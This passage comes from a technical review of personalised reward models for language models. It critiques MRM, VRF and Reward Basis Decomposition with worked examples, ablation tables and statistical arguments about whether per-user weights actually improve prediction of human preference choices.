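In MRM, every user begins with the same weights w₀. An inner loop adapts them to one user by gradient descent on the first part of the user's data, called the support set:

w_u = w₀ − α · ∇L_u(w₀)

Here L_u is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the support set, ∇L_u is its slope with respect to the weights, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose the starting weights are 0.5 for both concision and warmth, and Maya picks response A, which scores two points higher than B on concision and one point lower on warmth. The starting weights give this choice a probability of 0.62. With α = 0.5, the step adds 0.5 × 0.38 × (2, −1) to the weights. They become (0.88, 0.31), and the probability rises to 0.81. Stopping after one step keeps Maya's weights close to their starting values, whereas repeating the step indefinitely would make them grow without limit, because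 larger weights always fit a single choice better.

An outer loop then improves the start and the basis functions. It measures each user's loss on the second part of the data, the query set, using the adapted weights w_u. It combines these losses into one number, 𝒜, and updates

w₀ ← w₀ − β · ∇𝒜 and φ_k ← φ_k − β · ∇𝒜

where each slope is taken with respect to the quantity being updated, and β sets the size of the step. The calculation takes the inner step into account. The outer loop therefore looks for weights that predict well after one adjustment, which need not be the weights that predict best without any. This two-loop design comes from model-agnostic meta-learning, a technique from 2017 for training networks that can learn a new task from a few examples. Each user is one task.

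Cai and colleagues put 10% of each seen user's training comparisons in the support set and 90% in the query set. For a PRISM participant with about ten training comparisons, the inner loop would adapt to a single one.

### More weight on badly served users

An ordinary average of the query losses would let the model neglect people whose preferences are hard to predict. Cai and colleagues therefore give users with high losses more influence:

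𝒜 = Σ_u σ((L_u − τ)/γ) · L_u

In this formula, L_u is the user's query loss. The threshold τ separates the hardest users in each training batch from the rest, and γ controls how sharply the weight on a user's loss changes around τ. In the main experiments, a batch contains two users, and τ is set so that half count as hard. With the published γ of 0.5, if Maya's loss is 0.9, Tom's is 0.5, and τ is midway between them at 0.7, her loss is multiplied by 0.60 and his by 0.40.

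A high loss can mean that a user has unusual tastes or that they choose inconsistently, and the formula treats both cases alike. Cai and colleagues found that concentrating on the hardest 10% of users in larger batches gave lower overall accuracy than concentrating on the hardest half, and it didn't help the worst-served users either. One would expect this if many of the users who seemed hardest were difficult to predict because of noise. Dropping the easier users completely also worked less well than reducing their influence smoothly.

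### How much of the gain comes from newer embeddings

MRM computes its basis functions from embeddings produced by Skywork-Reward, the reward model that LoRe also uses. Cai and colleagues tested MRM with embeddings from two versions of Skywork-Reward. According to their code page, the older is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and the newer is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The pooled model and most of the other baselines used the older version, so only MRM's results with that version are directly comparable to theirs.

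| Unseen users | Pooled model, older embeddings | MRM, older embeddings | MRM, newer embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 64.2% | 64.9% | 65.2% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | 67.8% | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 68.2% | 69.5% | 69.8% |

On PRISM, MRM's method therefore accounts for 0.7 points of the one-point gain, and the newer embeddings account for the other 0.3. On TL;DR, the gain is 1.2 or 1.3 points when MRM uses the same embeddings as the baselines. Cai and colleagues mark improvements over the best baseline as statistically significant only for the version of MRM with the newer embeddings. The only baseline that also used those embeddings was the unchanged reward model. Without any training on these choices, the newer reward model predicts them better than the older one does, by 0.6 points on PRISM and 1.9 on TL;DR.

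A gain of 0.7 points is small enough for details of the procedure to matter. Cai and colleagues chose the number of training epochs by evaluating on held-out data, and their released scripts evaluate the model on the test set at regular intervals. If they used those test results to choose the number, MRM's reported accuracy would be slightly too high. The same choice could have helped the baselines, so the effect on the comparison is unclear.

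### How far the weights move

The published settings allow very little personalisation. Cai and colleagues' model card, *Meta Reward Modeling (MRM)* (2026), gives a command for evaluating the PRISM model with one inner step and a learning rate of 0.001. Both loops use Adam, an optimiser that divides each slope by a running estimate of its size. On the first step that estimate equals the slope's size, so each weight moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the user chose.

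The PRISM model has two weights per user. If each moves up or down by about 0.001, a new user can end up with only four possible pairs of weights, all very close to the starting pair. From starting weights of (0.5, 0.5), Maya's choice of A would give her (0.501, 0.499). Her reward for A would exceed her reward for B by 0.503, compared with 0.500 before her choice. A step this small can change which response ranks first only if the two basis functions favour different responses and the differences in their scores for the two responses are within about 0.4% of each other in size.

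The starting weights of 0.5 are only an example. Training could have made the real ones much smaller and the basis functions correspondingly larger, so that a change of 0.001 would matter more. Cai and colleagues also report that MRM's accuracy on unseen users rises steadily with the number of comparisons each user supplies, which would not happen if adaptation had no effect. The most direct test would be to measure accuracy on unseen users with the unadapted starting weights w₀, but they do not report this figure.

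### What the ablations suggest about personal weights

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested each reduced version on PRISM's unseen users with the older embeddings.

| Version | Average accuracy | Worst-served tenth of users |
|---|---|---|
| Complete MRM | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without extra emphasis on hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| One network, fully adapted to each user, instead of weighted basis functions | 63.8% | 37.2% |
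| Weights trained separately for each user, without meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% |

Without meta-learning, accuracy falls to 63.1%, which is below the pooled model's 64.2% and equal to what Cai and colleagues measured for LoRe. Meta-learning therefore seems to prevent the drop in accuracy that newly fitted weights can cause. But it could do so by keeping every user's reward function close to a good shared one, without capturing much about individuals.

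MRM loses more than half of its lead over the pooled model when it is trained without extra emphasis on hard users. This emphasis affects only training, and a pooled model would be a fairer baseline if its training also gave more influence to the users it predicts badly.

With a single basis function (K = 1), a user's weight can make MRM's predictions more or less confident but can't change which response ranks higher unless the weight's sign flips. MRM with K = 1 is therefore a pooled model in practice, trained with MRM's own procedure, and comparing it with K = 2 is the closest Cai and colleagues' experiments come to isolating the contribution of personal weights. They found that going from one basis function to two brought a slight improvement and that adding more brought no noticeable gain. They conclude that two are enough to capture how PRISM's users differ, but the result fits equally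 well with the view that there is little difference to capture.

### How chance produces badly served users

The worst-served tenth of users average 37.9% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. When there are few test comparisons, a user's measured accuracy depends partly on luck, so the lowest-scoring group tends to include the unluckiest users. The same applies to the even lower figures for the other methods, which Cai and colleagues take as evidence that those methods fail people with unusual preferences.

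If the model's true accuracy is 65% for every user and each user has ten test comparisons, 9.5% of users will have four or fewer correct predictions by chance. These users, plus a few of those with five correct, make up the worst tenth. Under the binomial distribution, they average 3.74 correct predictions out of ten. The same calculation for larger groups closely matches the published results.

| Group of unseen users | MRM's measured accuracy | Expected if every user's true accuracy is 65% |
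|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| Worst fifth | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Worst half | 53.2% | 52.8% |

So if users have about ten test comparisons each, these figures are no evidence that any group is harder to serve than another. Cai and colleagues do not state how many test comparisons each user had. Lee and colleagues averaged 9.1 per unseen user on a similar set of PRISM participants, and the published split that Eldagla and colleagues used has a median of 15. With 15 per user, chance alone would give the worst tenth of users an accuracy of 42.8%, so the measured 37.9% would suggest some real differences between users.

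Chance also accounts for most of the differences between versions of MRM. Without meta-learning, average accuracy is 63.1%. If every user's true accuracy were 63.1%, the worst tenth of users would still average 35.7% by chance, close to the measured 36.1%. The figure for the worst tenth therefore provides almost no information beyond the overall average.

The comparison is especially misleading for SynthesizeMe, which writes a description of each user that a language model then uses to judge responses. Cai and colleagues found its fine-tuned version the least reliable for the worst-served users, but to save time they tested it on only a quarter of each user's test comparisons. With three comparisons per user, the lowest-scoring tenth of users would average 19% by chance even if the true accuracy were 65% for every user.

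TL;DR is better suited to this analysis, because each worker has almost 2,000 test comparisons and luck matters much less. MRM also did best for the worst-served tenth of workers there, though that group is only four of the 40. On PRISM, researchers could identify the worst-served users from half of the test comparisons and measure their accuracy on the other half. The accuracy of users who were merely unlucky in the first half would then return to the average.

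### VRF: a distribution for each user

VRF describes each user by a Gaussian distribution in a 64-dimensional space. The centre μ_u represents the user's estimated tastes, and the standard deviations σ_u represent the uncertainty of that estimate. Like VPL, VRF uses an encoder network to infer the distribution from comparisons, but then converts it into explicit weights on K basis functions.

The encoder processes each comparison separately. A language model first turns the chosen and rejected responses into two lists of numbers. The encoder receives their average, which represents what the responses have in common, and their difference, which represents what the user preferred. It returns a centre μ_i and standard deviation σ_i for comparison i. VRF then combines the comparisons, separately in each dimension:

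μ_u = Σ (μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ (1 / σ_i²) and σ_u² = 1 / Σ (1 / σ_i²)

The quantity 1/σ_i² is the precision of comparison i. More precise comparisons count for more in the average. The precisions add up, so each comparison makes the estimate more certain.

This example uses one dimension instead of 64. Positive values mean a preference for concision, and negative values mean a preference for warmth. Maya clearly chooses concision over warmth in her first comparison. In her second, she picks a slightly warmer response, but the two responses also differ in other ways, so the encoder gives this comparison a larger standard deviation.

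| | Centre | Standard deviation | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Second comparison | −0.25 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Maya, combined | 0.35 | 0.45 | 5 |

A simple average of the two centres would be 0.125. The combined centre of 0.35 lies closer to her first, more informative choice.

### From distances to weights

Each basis function also has a Gaussian in the same space, with centre μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, which training adjusts. The closer a user's distribution lies to it, the larger the user's weight on that function:

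w_uk ∝ exp(−D²_uk / T), where D²_uk = (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²) / 64

D² is the squared Wasserstein distance divided by the number of dimensions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution must be moved and stretched to become the other. The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour the nearest basis function. The weights satisfy the simplex constraint.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the concision function is centred at 1 and the warmth function at −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.50. No division is needed in one dimension. Maya's squared distance is 0.65² + 0.05² ≈ 0.43 to concision and 1.35² + 0.05² ≈ 1.83 to warmth. With T = 1, her weights are 0.80 for concision and 0.20 for warmth. The simple average of her comparisons would have given 0.62 and 0.38.

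In this example, the two basis functions have the same standard deviation, so Maya's own standard deviation adds the same amount to both distances and does not affect her weights. Uncertainty about a user affects the weights only if the basis functions have different standard deviations, in which case greater uncertainty shifts weight towards the broader ones.

Contradictory choices don't increase the uncertainty either. Two comparisons with centres at 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.50, give a combined standard deviation of 0.35, the same as if both centres were at 1. Lee and colleagues intend VRF to assign more uncertainty to people with varied preferences, and they show a PRISM user whose choices span five basis functions and whose σ_u is higher than that of another user with the same number of comparisons. Under the formula, such a difference can only come from the standard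 deviations of the individual comparisons, which the encoder computes separately for each comparison.

### A loss that discounts conflicting rewards

VRF also changes the Bradley–Terry loss. Let d_k be the amount by which basis function k scores the chosen response above the rejected one. VRF calculates the weighted mean m and weighted variance s² of these differences,

m = Σ w_uk · d_k and s² = Σ w_uk · (d_k − m)²

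and gives the user's choice the probability

σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

where σ(·) is again the logistic function. When Maya picks A over B, the differences are 2 for concision and −1 for warmth. Her weights of 0.80 and 0.20 give m = 1.4, as in the ordinary factorised reward, and s² = 0.8 × 0.6² + 0.2 × 2.4² = 1.44. Dividing 1.4 by √1.57 leaves 1.12, so the predicted probability is 0.75 instead of 0.80.

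The variance s² measures disagreement between the basis functions, not uncertainty about the user. If Maya valued both qualities equally, s² would be largest for this pair, even if her weights were known with certainty. If the system wrongly gave her a weight of one on concision, s² would be zero and the prediction would be fully confident.

Dividing by a positive number never changes which response ranks first, so the new formula affects accuracy only through training. Choices on which the basis functions conflict strongly influence the model less, and the loss is lower when the basis functions agree on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Both effects could also improve a reward that is the same for everyone.

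The training objective has two other terms. One keeps the Gaussians of the basis functions a minimum distance apart. The other is a Kullback–Leibler penalty like VPL's, but it draws users towards a mixture of the basis functions' Gaussians instead of a single standard distribution, so a user can resemble one of several common types without a large penalty.

### Results on unseen users

Lee and colleagues tested VRF in the same experiments as their re-runs of LoRe and PReF, so VRF used the same small language model as the pooled model.

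| Unseen users | Pooled model | VRF | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 90.5% | 95.1% | 4.6 |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 91.0% | 94.7% | 3.7 |
| PersonalLLM, near uniform | 94.6% | 96.4% | 1.8 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 60.4% | 62.4% | 2.0 |
| PRISM | 60.2% | 61.6% | 1.4 |

On PersonalLLM, VRF's personal weights almost certainly explain a large part of the gain. In the most diverse setting, VRF removes about half of the pooled model's errors after nine comparisons per user, and the gain shrinks as the simulated users become more alike. PReF's 94.4% on seen users had already shown that personal tastes in this dataset can be learned, and VRF extends that level of performance to new users.

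The results on human choices are harder to interpret. PRISM's 623 unseen users had about 5,700 test comparisons in total, so a gain of 1.4 points corresponds to roughly 80 more correct predictions. The users supplied an average of 9.6 comparisons each for inferring their weights, well above the three or four at which fitting is hardest. VRF also had more settings to tune than the pooled model. Lee and colleagues searched over the number of basis functions and two temperature-like settings as well as the usual training settings, and this extra tuning could account for some of VRF's advantage.

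VRF gained little from a larger network. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models by updating only a few parameters, VRF's accuracy on PRISM's unseen users was 60.6% with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 61.2% with the 8-billion-parameter model. Both are below the 64.2% that Cai and colleagues' pooled model achieved. The two groups prepared PRISM differently, but the gap again suggests that the starting network matters more than either method of personalisation.

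### A missing control

The ablations show what happens to unseen users when Lee and colleagues remove or simplify one component of VRF.

| Version | PersonalLLM, very diverse | TL;DR, 150 comparisons | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Complete VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 92.5% | 60.8% | 58.1% |
| No minimum distance between basis functions | 91.4% | 60.8% | 58.2% |
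| No Kullback–Leibler penalty | 93.5% | 60.3% | 60.8% |
| Penalty towards one standard distribution | 91.4% | 60.8% | 60.3% |
| Simple average of a user's comparisons | 95.0% | 61.8% | 60.6% |

On PRISM, VRF is two points less accurate than the pooled model when trained with the ordinary loss, even though it gives every user personal weights, and 1.4 points more accurate when trained with the new loss. The new loss makes no difference to the pooled model, which has a single basis function, so the variance is always zero and the loss reduces to the ordinary one. A model with several basis functions and the same weights for everyone could benefit from the new loss, because the functions would act as an ensemble and differences between their outputs would be used to discount uncertain rewards.

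A model with the same weights for every user would separate the effect of better regularisation from the effect of personal weights. The simplest version would take the trained VRF model and give every unseen user the average of the seen users' weights. A stricter version would train the model with common weights from the start. Lee and colleagues don't report either version in the main text or the appendices, and they don't report a control that gives users another user's weights.

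One appendix examines how the weights are distributed. Each basis function is the most heavily weighted for some PRISM users, and the pattern is similar for seen and unseen users. This suggests that the encoder does not give everyone the same weights. But Kim and Kim's results for VPL showed that a model can distinguish between users without predicting their choices any better.

The best number of basis functions is also hard to explain if the functions represent distinct human tastes. Lee and colleagues found that VRF did best with 12 on PRISM, while MRM gained nothing from more than two. VRF's extra functions may help by making the ensemble more stable, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

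### Accuracy with one to nine comparisons

Lee and colleagues also tested the methods with one, three, five, seven and nine comparisons from each unseen PRISM user. VRF was the most accurate personalised method each time. Its lead over PAL, the next best, was largest with a single comparison, at 1.9 points. VRF was also ahead from the first comparison on PersonalLLM and TL;DR, while LoRe and PReF needed more data to improve.

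VRF's lead over other personalised methods is largest after a single comparison, which shows that it performs well with very little information, as it was designed to. But one noisy choice gives little information about a person, so this lead probably comes from a better shared reward or less harm from badly estimated weights. If VRF were learning individual tastes, its lead over a pooled model should grow with the number of comparisons, so plotting that lead would be more informative than plotting its lead over other personalised methods.

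### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if the choices it predicts with 70% probability occur about 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues measured calibration in two main ways, on seen and unseen users together. To compute calibration error, they sorted predictions into ten groups by probability and averaged the gap between predicted and actual frequencies. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the user's actual choice. Lower is better for both, and a model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.693.

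| Test | Calibration error, pooled | Calibration error, VRF | Log loss, pooled | Log loss, VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.258 | 0.175 |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.728 | 0.720 |
| PRISM | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.686 | 0.635 |

VRF was better calibrated in three of the four tests, and on PRISM its calibration error was two thirds lower. The pooled model was overconfident. On TL;DR, its log loss was worse than that of always predicting 50%, although it ranked about 60% of pairs correctly. The same was true of VRF with 150 comparisons per seen user.

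Developers can reduce this kind of overconfidence without personalisation by dividing all the rewards by one constant, chosen on validation data. This softens the probabilities and leaves every ranking unchanged. On PRISM, even a model that was right 60% of the time and always assigned 60% probability to its choice would have a log loss of about 0.67, lower than the pooled model's 0.686. VRF's log loss of 0.635 is lower still, so its confidence varies in an informative way between comparisons. It is unknown how much of VRF's improvement would remain against a recalibrated pooled model.

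Lee and colleagues also divided PRISM's unseen users into three groups by VRF's uncertainty about them, and VRF was the most accurate method in all three. A more useful test in practice would be whether the uncertainty σ_u identifies the users for whom personal weights do harm, because a system could then give those users the shared reward until they had made more comparisons.

### Choosing between generated responses

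Lee and colleagues tested whether higher accuracy leads to better answers by using best-of-N selection with eight candidates for each PRISM query. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini generated the candidates, each in a different style, such as "empathetic and principled" or "direct and structured". GPT-5.1 then judged, based on the user's profile, whether each method's pick suited the user better than the pooled model's pick. VRF had the highest win rate in every group of users, including those with only three to five comparisons.

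The results rank the methods but don't show the size of the benefit, because Lee and colleagues report win rates relative to the lowest rate in the experiment. The setup may also favor VRF. The eight styles came from labels that another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written for VRF's own basis functions, so the candidates differed along dimensions that VRF had learned to distinguish. As in PReF's tests on PRISM, a language model made the judgments instead of the participants.

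### The cost of adding a user

VRF's encoder calculates a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds. Like VPL's encoder, it is more than a hundred times faster than the gradient fitting in PAL, LoRe and PReF. Lee and colleagues estimate that calculating weights for a million users would take about ten minutes with the encoder and more than 30 hours with gradient fitting. These times exclude running the language model on the user's comparisons, which every method needs to do.

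A tenth of a second is hardly noticeable for a single person, and the system can store the weights after calculating them once. Speed matters more if the system updates everyone's weights frequently. But fitting about ten weights to about ten comparisons is a very small calculation once the basis functions' scores are stored, so a faster implementation could probably close much of the gap. MRM also adapts quickly, since it changes two weights in one step. Its extra computation is mainly in training, where the outer loop has to calculate how each change to the shared starting point would affect the result of the inner step.

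## Reward Basis Decomposition: a test of whether the personal weights add anything

A model with personal weights can beat a pooled one for reasons unrelated to the person, such as a better penalty on large weights. The direct check is to give every user the same weights in the same trained model and measure how much accuracy falls. Eldagla and colleagues built Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) around this check. It splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, which researchers can set to zero. On human choices from Community Alignment and PRISM, the deviations added nothing measurable. RBD did recover personal tastes that the researchers had planted, but those were probably much stronger and simpler than real ones.

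### A shared part and a deviation

RBD writes user u's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u belongs to the user. In the introduction's example, w̄ would be (0.5, 0.5), Maya's deviation (0.3, −0.3) and Tom's (−0.3, 0.3). Response A scores two points higher than B on concision and one point lower on warmth, so the shared part favours A by 0.5. Maya's deviation adds 0.9 to this and Tom's subtracts 0.9. Setting both deviations to zero leaves the pooled prediction, and average accuracy on this pair falls from 70% to 60%. That fall is the quantity RBD measures on real data.

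Like LoRe, RBD uses frozen embeddings from Skywork-Reward. Let z be the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let V be a table with 4,096 rows and one column per basis function. Then Vw̄ is a single direction in the embedding space, which serves as a reward for the whole population, and Vδ_u is the user's departure from it. Training minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−z · V(w̄ + δ_u))) + λ_pop · ‖Vw̄‖² + (λ_δ/N) · Σ_u ‖Vδ_u‖²

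The first sum runs over all n comparisons by N users. The other two terms penalise the length of the shared direction, Vw̄, and of each user's departure from it, Vδ_u, with separate strengths. Because the penalties apply to these products, enlarging the basis functions and shrinking the weights to match doesn't reduce them, whereas in PReF it can reduce the penalty.

### Opposite tastes with a single basis function

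RBD allows negative weights, which LoRe's simplex constraint rules out. With one basis function, the constraint forces every user's weight to equal one. If the function measures formality, and Maya likes formal answers while Tom dislikes them, LoRe has to predict the same choices for both. RBD can give Maya a positive weight and Tom a negative one. In a simulated population built to contain such conflicts, LoRe with one basis function scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing, and RBD scored 89.0%.

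Adding a second basis function removed the difference, with LoRe scoring 88.8%. LoRe can then learn a direction v and its opposite −v, and weights of w and 1 − w on these give (2w − 1)·v, which can point either way. The constraint therefore means that LoRe needs an extra basis function here, but with two or more it can still represent people with opposite tastes. Real annotators seem to need reversed weights only rarely. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD with one basis function to Community Alignment, the total weight was negative in 13 of 1,000 cases (200 people in each of five runs).

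### Community Alignment

The main test used 200 English-speaking annotators with a median of 225 pairs each, or about 75 separate choices, since each choice yields up to three pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators were told to judge only by their own opinion, so the data should show personal taste if any dataset does. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole conversation turns, 20% for choosing the settings and 20% for testing, so that pairs from the same choice stayed together.

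| Model | Held-out accuracy | Difference from the base reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | 64.0% | |
| LoRe, one basis function | 63.6% | −0.4 points |
| LoRe, five or more | 60.8% | −3.2 points |
| RBD, five or more | 67.0% | +3.0 points |

Removing all the personal deviations lowered RBD's accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, or about six of roughly 9,000 test pairs. Nearly all of its gain over the base reward model therefore came from the shared direction.

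LoRe's poor result comes mainly from overfitting. Eldagla and colleagues ran it without a penalty, as in its published objective, and it fitted nearly all the training pairs. RBD ranked only 72.5% of those pairs correctly but did better than LoRe on new ones. RBD scored 3.4 points higher than LoRe with one basis function, which is a pooled model. RBD still leads when everyone has the same weights, so using LoRe as the pooled baseline could lead someone to credit the personal weights wrongly. A better penalty alone can produce a gain of this size, which is larger than most of those reported on human choices.

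A strong penalty on personal deviations would make the result trivial. The settings that did best on validation data were 0.01 for λ_pop and 10 for λ_δ, the largest value in the initial search. Such a strong penalty probably kept the deviations small, so removing them would change little. Eldagla and colleagues therefore repeated the fit with nine penalty strengths, down to zero. The deviations still made no difference. Without a penalty, the difference was −0.12 points, with a spread of 0.24 between runs. Restricting the test to the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250, didn't reveal a benefit either.

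These results make an average gain of more than about half a point unlikely for this model on these data. The annotators may still have different tastes. Movva and colleagues found with formatting that real differences between people can exist in the data and still do little to improve predictions.

### New users do well with the shared reward

For the test on unseen users, Eldagla and colleagues trained on 140 of the 200 annotators and froze V and w̄. They then fitted a deviation for each of the other 60 people, using 5 to 50 pairs. The base reward model scored 63.8% on these people.

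| Pairs from each new user | Shared reward only | With a fitted deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never helped. The losses are about the same size as the variation between the three runs, so it is unclear whether adaptation was slightly harmful or made no difference. Five pairs may also contain less information than five separate comparisons, since they could come from just two choices.

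This test adds less evidence than it seems to, because the failure on new users may follow from the lack of personal structure found on the seen users. Training can shape a basis function only through the weights that users put on it. If nearly all users had the same weights, the data would have shaped one combination of the columns, Vw̄, and left the rest of V close to its random starting values. New users would then have adapted along almost arbitrary directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and no number of comparisons would have helped much.

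The evidence for the shared reward is stronger. It beat the base reward model by 2.9 points on people who were not in the training data, about the same margin as on people who were. Eldagla and colleagues also split 941 annotators into two groups and fitted a separate model to each. The first group's shared direction predicted 67.0% of the second group's held-out choices, compared with 67.2% for the second group's own shared direction. A new user therefore gets nearly the full benefit of the training data without answering any questions.

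### PRISM and another person's weights

PRISM has more people but much less data about each. Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD to 1,029 participants and tested it on 15,754 held-out pairs, a median of 15 per person. The shared direction scored 63.3%, compared with 59.0% for the base reward model. Adding the personal terms again gave no reliable improvement.

Reward Basis Decomposition also includes a control missing from PReF's study with volunteers, which scores each person's held-out pairs with the reward fitted to a different, randomly chosen person. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, the average advantage of a person's own reward over the other person's was about zero.

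This control is stricter than checking that weights differ between users, because random fitting errors also make them differ. But it can miss real differences in taste if a strong penalty pulls everyone's weights towards w̄, because Maya's and Tom's rewards are then almost the same and swapping them changes little. At the penalty strength used for most of the analysis, the personal directions were very similar to the shared one, so the tests with a weaker penalty are needed to support the result.

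A shared reward that helps predict one group of annotators' choices on one kind of prompt may also not carry over to other annotators or prompts. When Eldagla and colleagues applied the direction learned from PRISM to Community Alignment, it scored 59.8%, below the base reward model's 63.6%. A drop between datasets could be mistaken for evidence for personalisation even if a pooled model fitted to the new data would fix it.

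### Planted preferences in a simulated population

A method might find no personal preferences because it cannot detect them. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users with known tastes. They chose ten qualities of a text, mostly matters of style, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write pairs of responses that differ in only one quality. For each quality, the average difference between the embeddings of the paired responses gives a direction in embedding space. Each simulated user likes a few of these qualities and dislikes a few others.

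All users judged responses from the same pool, which had 20 responses to each of 60 prompts. If Claude had written separate responses for each user, one reward for everyone could have succeeded by giving higher scores to responses that suited the user they were written for. Training excluded the test prompts and all their responses. Each user supplied 240 pairs on average, about as many as a Community Alignment annotator.

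| Reward used to predict a simulated user's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base reward model | 48.0% |
| One direction fitted to everyone | 52.2% |
| Another user's direction | 57.7% |
| The user's own fitted direction | 91.1% |
| The user's true direction | 100% |

Over four runs, the user's own direction beat another user's by an average of about 40 points. RBD can therefore find large personal differences with the amount of data that Community Alignment supplies.

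But the planted population, with its 60 users and ten qualities, is simpler than it looks. With one basis function, RBD can predict only two sets of choices, one the exact reverse of the other, depending on the sign of the user's weight. That was enough for 89.0% accuracy, so most of the planted disagreement must be between two opposed groups, and finding a user's group is much easier than learning a subtle personal taste. In support of this reading, RBD's fitted direction was closest to the user's own true direction for only about half of the users, so it often predicted choices well without identifying the person. The simulated users also always choose consistently, and the researchers left out pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent.

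### A preference planted in PRISM

The second control keeps PRISM's real embeddings and its small amount of data per person. Eldagla and colleagues picked a direction in the embedding space, removed any preference that already lay along it, and divided people into two groups. They added a fixed amount of that direction to every chosen-minus-rejected difference in one group and subtracted the same amount in the other. Signal strength is this amount divided by the median length of a real difference. The table shows the results for a random direction, with 15 pairs per person.

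| Signal strength | Overall test accuracy | Personal reward | One reward for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| 0.5 | 82.7% | 87.7% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 82.6% | 89.8% | 53.2% |

Directions for confidence and fluency gave similar results, so the small number of pairs per person in PRISM doesn't by itself make personal preferences undetectable.

A signal of 0.5 is very strong, though. For a typical pair, it makes up about a fifth of the squared length of the altered difference, whereas the average direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions accounts for about 0.02%. Every pair in a group also carries the same signal. Making the signal eight times stronger did not improve overall accuracy, which suggests that even the weaker setting is well above the level where detection becomes difficult.

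Signals of, say, 0.01 to 0.2 would be more informative because they would show how large a personal preference has to be for RBD to detect it, and therefore how large a preference its failure on the real data rules out. Inconsistent choices would make the test even more realistic, since people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices. As things stand, RBD would probably have detected two large camps with opposite tastes in PRISM, but it could have missed weaker or rarer preferences.

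### What the embeddings may have lost

RBD searches for straight directions in the embedding space, and both planted signals lie along such directions. A real preference might not. For example, Maya might want short answers about tax and long ones about grief, while Tom wants the reverse, and the embeddings may not represent this contrast along any one direction. A more serious problem is that the embeddings could lack the information altogether. Skywork-Reward was trained on pooled preferences to give a single score. This training favoured keeping features that help predict which response people generally prefer, but did not similarly favour keeping features on which people are evenly split.

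Some results from Eldagla and colleagues support this concern. Their directions for eleven qualities, including confidence, safety and creativity, spanned the equivalent of only about 3.5 independent dimensions. The directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98. The embeddings may thus merge qualities that a person could weigh separately. Part of the overlap may instead come from the example texts, since Claude could have written similar pairs for both qualities. When another language model wrote the examples, the direction for creativity hardly changed, but the one for repetition partly reversed.

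Fine-tuning the whole network could restore distinctions lost in the frozen embeddings, which is the best reason not to generalise too far from RBD's result. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their network, and VRF beat the pooled model by one or two points on human choices. But LoRe and PAL used the same fine-tuned network and gained little or nothing on PRISM. If frozen embeddings were the main obstacle, these methods should have benefited too. VRF's gain may come from its loss function rather than its personal weights, and RBD's large improvement from a better shared direction makes this more plausible.

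### Tests with fine-tuned networks

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods using the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. On TL;DR, they used the five workers who had labelled the most summaries. Neither frozen embeddings nor a shortage of data seriously limited most of the methods, one of which fine-tuned a separate reward model for each worker. Even so, every method did about as well as the pooled model except one, which showed a language model a few of the worker's past choices and did worse. On a synthetic dataset whose users had opposite tastes by design, the methods differed by up to 36 points.

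Dong and colleagues attribute the TL;DR result to a lack of disagreement, because each worker sided with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. Those figures overstate how much the workers agree, because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority. If five people judged the same pairs at random, each would side with the majority 69% of the time. The comparison also covers only workers whose choices were in the training data, so it doesn't test few-shot adaptation. It is still useful because the personal models had plenty of data and full control of the network, yet showed no clear advantage.

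Other ways of using a person's history give similar results. Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a network to predict someone's next choice from their earlier comparisons, without assuming that the reward is a weighted sum. In tests by Cai and colleagues, it matched the pooled model's 64.2% on PRISM's unseen users and beat it by 0.2 and 0.4 points in the two TL;DR settings. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* describes each user in words. These descriptions significantly improved an ordinary language model's judgments of responses, but improved fine-tuned reward models only slightly. This may be because the descriptions partly convey what annotators generally like, which a fine-tuned model has already learned.

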